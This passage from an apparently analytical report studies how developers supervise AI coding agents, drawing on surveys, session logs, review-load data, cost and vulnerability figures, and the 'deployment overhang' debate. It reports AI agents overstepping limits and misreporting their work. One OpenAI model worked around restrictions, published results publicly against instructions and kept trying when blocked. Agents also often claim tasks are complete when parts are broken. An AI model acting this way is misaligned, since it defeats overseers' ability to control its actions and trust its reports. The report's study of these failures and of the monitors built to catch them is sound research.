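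Failed tool calls suggest the opposite. They are mostly the agent's own errors, regardless of what the developer wants, and Wink also reduced them by only 4.2%. If Wink reduces mistakes in general by that much, interventions fell by as much as they would if mistakes caused all of them. This comparison likely understates Wink's effect on mistakes, because many failed calls are probably harmless slips that the agent would fix on the next attempt and that Wink was never meant to prevent.

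Timing may also have reduced the effect. Wink can respond only after a misbehaviour has begun, and by then the developer may have noticed it. Its advice sometimes led the agent to stop and ask the user for input, which added user turns. The effect was therefore small partly because Wink's correction was weak, so the trial can't show how many interventions have causes other than agent error. It does show more directly than the logs that some interventions come from the agent's mistakes, since reducing the mistakes reduced the interventions.

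### What a more capable model would change

Better models should make many interventions to correct mistakes unnecessary, though some kinds will decline faster than others. At Meta, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2% of runs, compared with 18.7% for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made unrequested changes in 5.2% of runs, compared with 6.6% for Sonnet. But Opus got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%), and the two models had about the same rate of tool failures. If engineers gave Opus harder tasks, the comparison understates its advantage.

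In the 20,574-session study, episodes of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the drop may be due to the growing number of command-line sessions, which had 0.05 episodes per message, compared with 0.13 in editors. Over the same period, the share of episodes involving faulty code or misdiagnoses shrank in both settings, while the share involving broken instructions grew. This suggests that agents improved faster at writing code than at doing what developers told them, though it doesn't mean that they broke more instructions than before. Tang and colleagues think training may be responsible, since it is easier to reward an agent for passing tests than for respecting a developer's limits.

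More capable agents would prevent only some of the interventions caused by missing context. They could search the project's documents more thoroughly, or recognize that they should ask before changing a live database. But they still couldn't discover an unwritten agreement with a partner company. If an agent asked Ines about the database, she wouldn't have to interrupt, but it would still need her answer.

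Indecision would mostly remain even with better models, because it concerns what the person wants. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, separates planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Better models could take over most of the remaining execution decisions, but the person would still have to decide what she wants built. Models could help by showing her options or a quick first version, which she would have to look at and respond to. If a first version takes seconds instead of minutes, she might go through more rounds.

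The user's knowledge also affects how far an agent gets on one instruction. In the same analysis, a prompt led to about 12 actions in sessions where Claude rated the user an expert on the task, and about five where it rated the user a novice. The gap appeared within every kind of work and at every level of task value. Experts may give clearer instructions, or be more willing to hand over larger pieces of work.

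If models were better, some developers would also hand over tasks that they can currently do faster themselves. Better models would have less effect on the half of Wu and colleagues' respondents who sometimes do a task themselves because they want to understand the problem or practise a skill.

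## What checking an agent's work costs

Some of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed do a task themselves when guiding an agent would take more effort than the work itself. Much of that effort does not appear in a log of turns. For example, a developer may spend twenty minutes planning before her first message and another twenty reading code after the last one.

Two small studies describe this work in detail. Dhanorkar and colleagues held their 17 interviews in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Park and colleagues watched each of their 19 developers spend about 40 minutes on a task from a real project. They then looked for the same activities in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, chosen for having the most passages about supervision. Both studies lean towards experienced users, and the threads also lean towards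 people with a lot to say about supervision.

### Before, during and after a run

The two studies divide the work differently but cover nearly the same ground.

| | Dhanorkar and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A priori control, co-planning | Plan |
| During the run | Real-time monitoring | Monitor, Wait |
| After the run | Post hoc review | Review, Teach, Manual Fix, Update Assets |

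The supervisor of an industrial robot makes a plan, then translates it into commands. Park and colleagues found that coding agents mostly remove the second step because they can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. Developers often revise the plan several times before handing it over. Some on Reddit have the agent ask them questions until nothing seems to be missing, and others ask two models for competing plans and compare them. The finished plan may list the files the agent is allowed to change and give a one-line definition of "done", such as a particular test passing with no changes outside one file.

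The interviewees found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needs. One tells the agent to write Python even where that seems obvious. Another sometimes writes the central piece of code by hand and leaves the rest to the agent. Agents guess badly when given too little detail, but writing too much can use up the time the agent was supposed to save. Some Reddit users report that careful planning lets them leave agents running for days, but these are individual accounts. Park and colleagues leave testing whether more planning reduces later correction to future studies.

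Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely watched the agent during a run, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already split their tasks into small pieces, so each run was short and easy to check afterwards. The developers noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Stepping in didn't always help. One developer found that a redirected agent doesn't get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

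This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of experienced users monitoring the agent, and with Wu and colleagues' survey, in which most developers said they watch its output. But the interviews are a year older than the survey, and the interviewees gave their agents fairly small tasks. The developers who said they watch the output could also mean that they glance at it occasionally.

The interviewees talked about review more than anything else. Review also accounts for about a third of the 1,114 passages that Park and colleagues marked in their first 30 threads, compared with 7% for monitoring. These shares reflect what people write about rather than how they spend their time. One interviewee reads and approves every line of code that goes into a larger system, because colleagues make decisions that rely on the developer knowing how it works. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild"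 on a demo. Review often includes trying the program out. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers tested or debugged the code by hand in 21 of 33 issues. When the problem was visible on screen, looking at it was easier than uploading images for the agent to interpret.

Code written by someone else, including an agent, is slow to read. One interviewee spent quite a while working out how the code functioned to make a change as small as a font size. Each correction can also require another full review, because the agent may have changed other things too. If a change takes ten minutes to read and the agent needs three attempts, the developer spends half an hour reading.

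To avoid making the same correction twice, some developers add a rule to the project's instruction file or write a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. One Reddit user's hook runs the most relevant test after every edit, so that failures show up before the agent builds on the mistake. Another prefers hooks to written rules because an agent can disregard a rule once the conversation gets long. Others give the first round of review to a second agent, often from a different company, hoping it will catch mistakes the first one misses. These measures take time to set up and maintain, so they are worthwhile mainly for problems that keep coming back.

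### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the interviewees used four rules of thumb to avoid reading everything:

- If the plan was good, assume that the agent followed it.
- If the tests pass, assume that the code is correct.
- Skim the code or the agent's summary, and look closer only if something seems off.
- In an unfamiliar language or library, trust the agent.

The rule about plans looks risky because, in the transcripts Tang and colleagues studied, developers objected most often to agents breaking explicit instructions. Agents may still follow most plans, but a developer can't tell from reading a plan whether the agent followed it.

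Passing tests are better evidence if the tests are good. One interviewee argued that with guaranteed tests, nobody would need to look at the source code. But the agent often writes the tests too, so the code and the tests can contain the same misunderstanding. Tests also tend to miss problems outside the project. If Ines's agent had converted every discount code in her shop's database to capitals, her tests might well have passed even though the change would have broken the partner's newsletter system.

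Trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know well is the weakest of the four, because she checks least where mistakes are hardest for her to notice. One interviewee, who hadn't known Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another gives the same prompt to two agents and is more confident when they agree. That is reasonable if the two models tend to make different mistakes, but much less so if they tend to make the same ones.

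Developers still read agents' work despite these shortcuts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers compare the agent's output with the requirements and 56% inspect diffs, while 38% rely on automated tests and 12% on another AI tool. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since agents produce too much for anyone to follow completely. Whether a quick look is enough depends on how long a proper check takes and what happens to the mistakes the quick look misses.

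### How often to check

A simple model helps to show how these costs interact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer checks the agent's work every T minutes and each check costs her c minutes. The agent takes r wrong turns per minute, and each check reveals any wrong turn since the last one. Because a wrong turn is equally likely at any point between two checks, the agent will on average have wasted half the interval, or T/2 minutes, by the time she finds it. The overhead for each minute that the agent runs is then

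c/T + rT/2

The first part is the cost of checking, which falls as the interval gets longer. The second is the cost of wasted work, which rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at

T = √(2c/r)

If a check takes two minutes and the agent takes one wrong turn an hour, the best interval between checks is √240, or about 15 minutes. The developer then spends about eight minutes of every hour on checks and loses another eight to wasted work, an overhead of 26%. The interval doesn't need to be very precise, since checking half or twice as often raises the overhead only to 32%.

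| Case | Best interval | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute checks, one wrong turn an hour | 15 min | 26% |
| Checks take 30 seconds | 8 min | 13% |
| One wrong turn every four hours | 31 min | 13% |
| Large changes are disproportionately hard to review | 10 min | 38% |
| Damage grows until someone notices | 8 min | 52% |
| Each check misses half of the wrong turns | 9 min | 45% |

The overhead halves if each check takes a quarter of the effort, or if the agent goes wrong a quarter as often. The first change shortens the best interval between checks, while the second lengthens it. Shorter agent turns could therefore mean that supervision has improved, for example because a tool has made changes easier to read.

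With numbers like these, the model can't account for the 45-second median turn. If the agent goes wrong once an hour, checking every 45 seconds makes sense only if each check takes about a third of a second. This fits the earlier evidence that many short turns end because the agent has finished a small request.

**Large changes.** Larger changes shorten the best interval only if a change that is twice as large takes more than twice as long to review, perhaps because the developer has to work out how more parts fit together. If reading time grew in proportion to size, the best interval would stay the same, because her total reading time would be the same in one sitting or in four. The table accounts for the extra reading time by adding kT² minutes to each check, with k = 0.01, so ten minutes of agent work add one minute of reading and 20 minutes add four. The best interval becomes √(2c/(r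 + 2k)), or about 10 minutes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers said that large or multi-file changes are difficult to review, but this doesn't show how quickly the difficulty grows with size.

Suppose the agent is working on a live database, and every minute that a mistake goes unnoticed adds three minutes of repair work. Each unnoticed minute then wastes four in total, and the best interval between checks falls to about eight minutes. Checking more often limits damage that builds up over time, but it can't prevent the agent from deleting the database in a single step.

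**Missed mistakes.** Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 51% find it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. If each check has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, the mistake goes unnoticed for one extra interval on average. This raises the waste from 0.5T to 1.5T and the overhead from 26% to 45%.

A 30-second glance that catches half of the mistakes gives an overhead of 22%, slightly less than the overhead of a two-minute check that catches them all. Skimming can therefore be sensible if a later check will catch what the earlier one missed. It works badly for mistakes that look right at every check, and for the last check before release.

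The model also gives the same weight to a minute of the agent's wasted work as to a minute of the developer's time. If she is doing something else while the agent runs, a wasted minute might matter only a quarter as much, and the best interval between checks would double to 31 minutes. That is one reason to leave an agent alone, as developers do in Park and colleagues' Wait stage. A wrong turn can also waste more than the work done since the last check, because developers who can't redirect the agent have to start over.

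### The load on individual developers

Most developers say agents save them work, but many also find supervision hard. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said the same of the mental effort their tasks required. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The activities most often rated this way were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

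Developers can find supervision demanding and still have a lighter workload. Respondents reported how demanding each activity was, not how long it took, and an hour of difficult reading may be less work than a day of writing code. Half of respondents reported both a lighter workload and at least five demanding activities. By a rough calculation from the published shares, 79% of those with at least five demanding activities reported a lighter workload, compared with about 90% of the others.

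People can misjudge how much AI helps them. Wu and colleagues recount METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% shouldn't be applied to current agents. The developers' misjudgment is still a reason for caution about the 83%.

Most developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. They can't safely skip checking, though, since 41% often see agents claim that a task is complete when parts are missing or broken. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

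Survey respondents who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they hadn't understood, with a correlation of 0.24. Divided attention may lead people to approve code without understanding it, or people who don't understand the code may find everything about supervising it harder. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

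### When the reviewers can't keep up

Before agents, code review took 10% to 15% of developers' time, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of review comments written by agents. That is four to six hours of a 40-hour week. Reviewing twice as much code in the same way would take eight to twelve hours.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

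AI probably caused only part of that increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Stricter methods give smaller effects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. For reviewers, however, the number of pull requests matters more than what caused it.

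The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mostly by changing how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
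| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did at least as much careful reviewing in total as before. If these shares and the growth in volume refer to about the same period, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so these figures don't show exactly how much scrutiny was lost. The clearest change is in the number of pull requests that no human reviewed, which grew about ninefold by the same calculation.

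Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret this as a sign that human review is a bottleneck. The 20% refers to elapsed time, though, and a pull request that waits a day may need only five minutes of reading. The labelled work might also have been more complicated.

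After the same adjustments, a pull request with the AI label was about as likely to get a human review as one without it. Human review fell for both kinds, so volume or company policy seems a better explanation than reviewers treating AI-written code differently.

Reviews may also have been getting lighter regardless of agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, which Awan takes as evidence of a wider trend. He et al. had no such comparison group for their review figures, so those figures show how the company changed over time but can't separate the effect of agents from a wider trend.

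Awan's result doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the wider trend, because developers in the comparison repositories may have used AI in ways the records don't show, or picked up new habits on other projects. The result is also weak evidence of what happens when each reviewer's load doubles, unless the repositories in the study saw a similar increase. The company's figures show that human review didn't keep pace with the volume of code, but Awan's result shows that agents didn't necessarily cause a change in review habits that followed their arrival.

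Automated review is common in public projects too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. Among those with a recorded review, 58% of the agent-written ones and 53% of the human-written ones had reviews only from agents, though people may have read some of these without commenting. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, so some of what looks like review is further prompting.

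A second person rarely reviews an agent's work. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 pull requests written with Copilot, Codex or Claude Code in 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, a single developer both reviewed and edited the agent's work in 78.9% of them. The share is close to nine in ten if it includes pull requests that one person reviewed but didn't edit.

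The median repository had only one or two such pull requests in three months, so this pattern doesn't mean that most of these developers were overloaded. But it also held in small teams with more than 30 such pull requests. A reviewer who also wrote the prompt may overlook the same things twice, such as a requirement she forgot to mention.

Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. The similar rates are only weak evidence that a second person adds nothing, because people working alone most often handled new features, while groups most often handled fixes. The data also stop at the merge, so they can't show whether a second reader would have prevented later problems.

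## Results under close and loose supervision

A developer who supervises an agent closely may be wasting some of its ability, or may be avoiding mistakes that would be more burdensome than the supervision. Anthropic leans towards the first view, claiming that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang" and describes it as significant.

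Leaving some of an agent's autonomy unused costs the developer something only if the results would have been about as good with less supervision. Even if the agent could keep working for longer without getting stuck, that wouldn't be enough to show that the results would have been as good.

### The case for a deployment overhang

The longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length between late September 2025 and early January 2026, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that each new model should have caused a jump if the models' ability were the only limit on how long people let them run. It infers from the steady growth that existing models were capable of more than people had been using them for.

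Smooth growth can have other causes. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool, that they gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. Growing trust and ambition are consistent with an overhang. Product improvements fit less well, because better software around the model makes the agent more capable even if the model stays the same, and people may have been using that new ability as it arrived.

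The pattern is also less smooth outside those months. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads Anthropic's chart as showing a dip when the user base doubled and a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out. Jellyfish Research found a clearer jump in its own data. The 99.9th-percentile turn stayed between 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes soon after people started using Opus 4.7, then settled back to about 90 minutes. Early users of a new model are probably the keenest to test its limits, so the spike may reflect who was using Opus 4.7 more than the model's capabilities.

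Even if the model hadn't changed between September and January, the growth in turn length would show only that it could already work for 45 minutes in September. Turn length doesn't show whether the extra 20 minutes produced anything useful.

Anthropic also compares METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with its own 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn, which lasts about 42 minutes. It says the two measures are not directly comparable, but concludes from them together that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The gap could come entirely from the units, because METR's estimate counts human working time and Anthropic's figure counts the agent's running time. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in about 42 minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code may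 already contain tasks about as large as those in METR's estimate.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months that their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A better agent would explain both changes, and the models and the product did improve over those months. If that was the cause, people supervised the agent less closely because it had become more capable and needed less help, which is close to the opposite of an overhang.

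The success figure is also hard to interpret. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and decided whether each task had succeeded. Anthropic reports the change for the most complex level without giving the rates, so success could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The intervention figure appears to cover sessions at all four levels, so most of its fall could have come from easier work.

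The two figures may not be independent. If Claude treats a user's complaints as a sign of failure, fewer complaints will raise the measured success rate even if the work is no better. A judge that reads only the transcript may also count a task as a success when the agent wrongly reports it as finished, especially if nobody has checked and objected.

Anthropic's staff are also unusual users. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) counts them among the earliest adopters of AI, so what works for them may not work for someone new to the tool.

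### Heavier delegation at OpenAI

A comparison by Johnston and colleagues supports the overhang argument without relying on changes over time. OpenAI's staff use the same product as outside Codex users, but most of them run several agents at once, while most outside users never do. In the week to 11 June 2026, 96.2% of active staff users also invoked at least one skill (reusable instructions for a recurring task), compared with 30.4% of users in other organisations and 25.7% of individuals.

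Use varies widely even where the same model is available, which suggests to Johnston and colleagues that training, access to files and company habits matter as well as what the model can do. At OpenAI, for example, teams such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI-generated text, with ChatGPT producing the rest, and within a month the share had reached 75%. Codex seems unlikely to have improved that much at legal work in four weeks, and the company was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time.

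But OpenAI's staff can also afford to delegate more freely, because they have no usage limits and an extra run costs them little. Suppose a run costs an outside user $5 and saves her $20 of work if it succeeds. She should start it only if the chance of success is above 25%. If the run were free, she could try it at much lower odds, as long as she could recognise a failure quickly. Outside users who delegate less may therefore be making the right decision given what they pay.

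Between November 2025 and June 2026, the amount of text that AI tools generated for the median OpenAI researcher grew more than fiftyfold. That total includes failed attempts and work that nobody used, so heavy use doesn't necessarily mean good results.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that at OpenAI, more than half of successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention over the previous six months. OpenAI gave the figure in September 2026, when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, but the figure also leaves out failed tasks, some of which might have succeeded if a person had stepped in.

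Many people could probably delegate more work to coding agents than they do, particularly if they have never been shown how. Whether they would benefit depends on how the work turns out when they supervise it less.

### Survival, cost and security in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues compare vibe coding with human-only sessions, in which the agent wrote none of the committed code, and collaborative sessions, which fall in between.

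| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Share of the agent's lines that reached the commit | not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| Flagged vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

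Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the agent's code survived by replaying every edit in order and tracking which lines came from the agent. Vibe coders deleted 26.7% of the agent's lines before committing, compared with 31.7% in collaborative sessions. The researchers note that the agent may have produced code closer to what vibe coders wanted, or that vibe coders may have looked at it less carefully.

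The definition also slightly favours vibe coding, because a session counts as collaborative if the developer rewrites more than a few of the agent's lines by hand. The survival figures are sensitive to who is in the dataset. Across all sessions, 44.3% of the agent's lines reached the commit in the April release and 59.4% in the September release. This 15-point change is larger than the nine-point gap between the two modes.

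Vibe coding costs about three times as much per committed line as collaborative coding, but part of that difference comes from how the figure is calculated. The cost covers only the agent's work, while the committed lines include those the developer wrote, which lowers the average cost per line. Human-only sessions, for example, cost $1.33 per 100 lines even though the agent wrote none of those lines.

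Agents wrote 55.3% of the committed code on average, which implies about 42% in collaborative sessions. Dividing the collaborative cost of $0.92 by 0.42 gives around $2.20 per 100 agent-written lines, so vibe coding would cost about a quarter more, not three times as much. This estimate is rough because it mixes medians with averages and because part of the collaborative cost went on explaining or testing code, but much of the gap probably comes from how lines are counted.

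The sums are also small compared with a developer's pay. The published difference of $1.79 per 100 lines is less than two minutes of work for someone who costs her employer $60 an hour. The session times in the table don't help much here because they leave out the time a developer spends coding before or after the session, which is likely to be longer when she writes part of the code.

**Security.** Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security flaws, on each project before and after every commit. They counted a vulnerability as introduced if Semgrep flagged it only after the commit and in a file the commit had changed. Vibe coding introduced about one vulnerability per 2,100 added lines, roughly 3.2 times the rate of collaborative coding, which introduced about one per 6,700. Commits in both modes fixed flagged problems at the same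 rate, 0.08 per 1,000 lines.

A pattern that Semgrep flags isn't necessarily a flaw an attacker could use. One rule produced 33% of the flags. It checks whether files that set up automated GitHub workflows refer to someone else's code by a label that the owner can later move to different code. This is a real risk, but it concerns how a project is set up rather than how well its program is written. A second rule, about building file paths in JavaScript, produced another 13%. Baumann and colleagues give these shares only for all commits together, so the gap between vibe coding and the other modes could be larger or smaller without these two rules. For example, if vibe coders start more new projects, they will also write more workflow files.

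Differences in commit size may also distort the comparison. The vulnerability rate for all commits combined is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. Even allowing for rounding, this means vibe coding accounts for at most about 6% of the added lines, although it makes up 41% of sessions. The other commits must be much larger on average. If many of them contain copied or automatically generated files, those lines would lower the vulnerability rate without making the rest of the code safer.

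None of these results shows what would happen if the same developer supervised the same task less closely, because developers choose how to work. They may let the agent write everything when they are building a quick prototype or don't know the language well enough to spot a flaw, but write the sensitive parts of a payment system themselves. Baumann and colleagues adjusted the cost comparison for the type of request and project, but the vulnerability rates are unadjusted averages.

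Vibe coding is also a poor measure of loose supervision. Ines's session counts as vibe coding even though she supervised it closely. A session in which the developer wrote half the code would count as collaborative, even if she accepted the agent's half without reading it.

The abandoned sessions missing from SWE-chat could also distort the comparison. Baumann and colleagues calculate their possible effect on another measure, a success rating from 0 to 100 that a language model gave each session. The average rating is 73.2, but it would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero. A similar correction might affect one mode more than another.

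Still, less careful review by vibe coders could explain both the higher code survival and the greater number of flagged vulnerabilities, because they would delete less code and miss more flaws. This is only a hypothesis to test, since many other explanations fit the same figures.

### Output from long turns

Jellyfish reports that turns below the 90th percentile in length led to an average of 0.020 commits each, while turns above the 99.9th percentile led to 0.404, about 20 times as many. The averages for merged pull requests were 0.016 and 0.178. Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive.

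The longest turns produce more commits on average than shorter turns, but fewer per minute. They last at least 94 minutes, so they produce at most 0.0043 commits a minute. If the shorter turns average two minutes, they produce 0.010, more than twice as many. Some of the longest turns consist largely of waiting for tests or other systems, which lowers their rate. Output per turn matters more if the developer's attention is scarce, because a message that starts one of the longest turns leads to 20 times as many commits as one that starts a shorter turn. This comparison leaves out the attention she needs to check the result.

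Jellyfish also measured supervision as the share of time a person was actively involved. It calls supervision low if the share is 30% or less and high if it is above 50%. Among the longest turns, 83% had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Much of this difference arises because the share falls as turns get longer, even if the developer types the same amount. A developer who types for one minute before a one-minute turn is active for half the time, but if the same message starts a 94-minute turn, she is active for about 1% of it. The measure also depends on typing, so it doesn't count time spent silently watching the agent.

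Long turns added an average of about 11,800 net lines of code (lines added minus lines deleted) under low supervision and about 1,000 under high supervision. The gap doesn't appear among shorter turns.

People may have typed more because the agent was going wrong, which would also explain the low output. They may also have been more involved in tasks that need careful thought and little code. Jellyfish mentions both possibilities, and adds that an agent left alone may drift and produce a lot of code without reaching a stable solution. The mix of features, fixes and other work was similar for short and long turns, so the type of work probably doesn't explain the difference. But these categories are a poor guide to difficulty, since a "fix" can be one line or a week's work.

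It is also unclear whether 11,800 lines are a good thing. Reading them at ten lines a minute would take a person almost 20 hours. The longest turns average fewer than one merged pull request per five turns, which means many had no merged work that Jellyfish could link to them.

Lines of code measure the size of a change, not its value. Ines's final fix changed how the shop compares discount codes, which might take a few lines. The script she stopped would have been longer and would have broken a partner's system. A developer who replaces three copies of a function with one improves the project but reduces its line count.

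Measuring per line also makes wordy code look better than it is. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines where 100 would do, at the same cost and with the same single vulnerability. Its cost and vulnerabilities per line halve, but the project gains nothing and someone has twice as much code to read. The SWE-chat figures therefore understate the disadvantages of vibe coding if it produces wordier code, and overstate them if it produces more compact code.

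### How the supervisor's knowledge affects results

Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions compares results per session instead of per line. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user saying the result was right.

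| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

These rates compare sessions matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and the user's broad occupational group. Most of the improvement is between novice and intermediate users, and experts gain little more. A session counted as having trouble if its transcript contained evidence of a problem, such as a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

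Experts also get more than twice as many actions from the agent per message as novices do, so the people who let the agent do more between messages are the ones who get better results. But experts can describe the job precisely and know what to check at the end, which could make their long turns more likely to succeed. A novice wouldn't necessarily do better by sending fewer messages.

The expertise ratings aren't fully independent of the results. Claude based them on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A user who asks for tests therefore looks more expert, and is also more likely to end up with the passing tests that allow a success to count as verified. A session that goes badly may also make the user look less competent. The method probably doesn't explain the whole link, though, because there is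 still a gap of about 15 points on the looser measure, at least partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence.

Knowing the task seems to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were almost identical, at 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, but Anthropic suggests this may be because they are more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted.

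Anthropic can't observe what happened to the code after the session. A lawyer's contract-checking script can count as a success even if it contains a security flaw that a programmer would have noticed. Success at the end of a session is therefore better evidence about prototypes and personal tools than about code that other people will depend on.

### Rare and severe harm

Average results can look good even if loose supervision occasionally leads to serious harm. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would most likely be missing from SWE-chat, which has only about 18,000.

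OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that the company made available to some of its staff. The model sometimes acted against instructions and worked around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, it published results on a public site after being told to share them only within the company. When a restriction blocked it, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user.

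OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught the behaviour, so it paused access. It then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows each whole run and can pause it, because a series of steps can lead to an outcome that no single step reveals. When OpenAI repeated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

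OpenAI doesn't say how many runs there were or how many went wrong, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The model was also unlike those most developers were using. But the case shows a weakness in the overhang argument. The persistence that lets a model work for longer also gives it more opportunities to do something its user would have stopped. Its ability to complete long tasks is therefore not enough to show that people should let it run unattended.

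Whether closer supervision is worth the time depends on how often such harm occurs and how bad it is. Tang and colleagues found eleven episodes of hard-to-reverse damage, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. If two extra minutes of checking per session would have prevented all of them, developers would have spent about 62 hours checking for each accident avoided. That would be too much time if the typical accident destroyed an afternoon's uncommitted work, but well worth it if the accident destroyed a company's customer records.

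The rate could also be higher under looser supervision, since the developers in these sessions were already catching mistakes. How much supervision an agent needs depends heavily on what is at stake. A developer could reasonably leave an agent alone for an hour with a copy of her project but watch it constantly when it works on the live database.

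## Measuring an agent together with its supervisor

Time horizons measure what an agent can do without human help. A measure of an agent in ordinary use also has to include how much and what kind of help each task took, and whether someone who knows the project would accept the result.

Ines spent about 20 minutes on a job that might have taken her an hour by hand. A test that grades only the finished code would give the same score to an agent that needed two minutes of her time and one that needed 50. The kind of help matters too, because any agent would have needed some of the information she gave, for example about the partner company.

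### Building a simulated user

A fair comparison of agents requires the same supervisor for each one, but a developer who repeats a task a dozen times will learn from it. Resending recorded messages doesn't work either, because each message was a reply to what the original agent did. For example, "Leave the stored codes alone" would make little sense to an agent that never touched them. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore use a language model to play the user.

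Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the 109 tasks in *SWE-Together* from 11,260 recorded sessions; 48 of the tasks came from SWE-chat. For each task, the user simulator has a description of the real user's goal and constraints and of what led to each follow-up message. After every agent turn, it stays silent by default but can send one message to ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to look at something outside the conversation.

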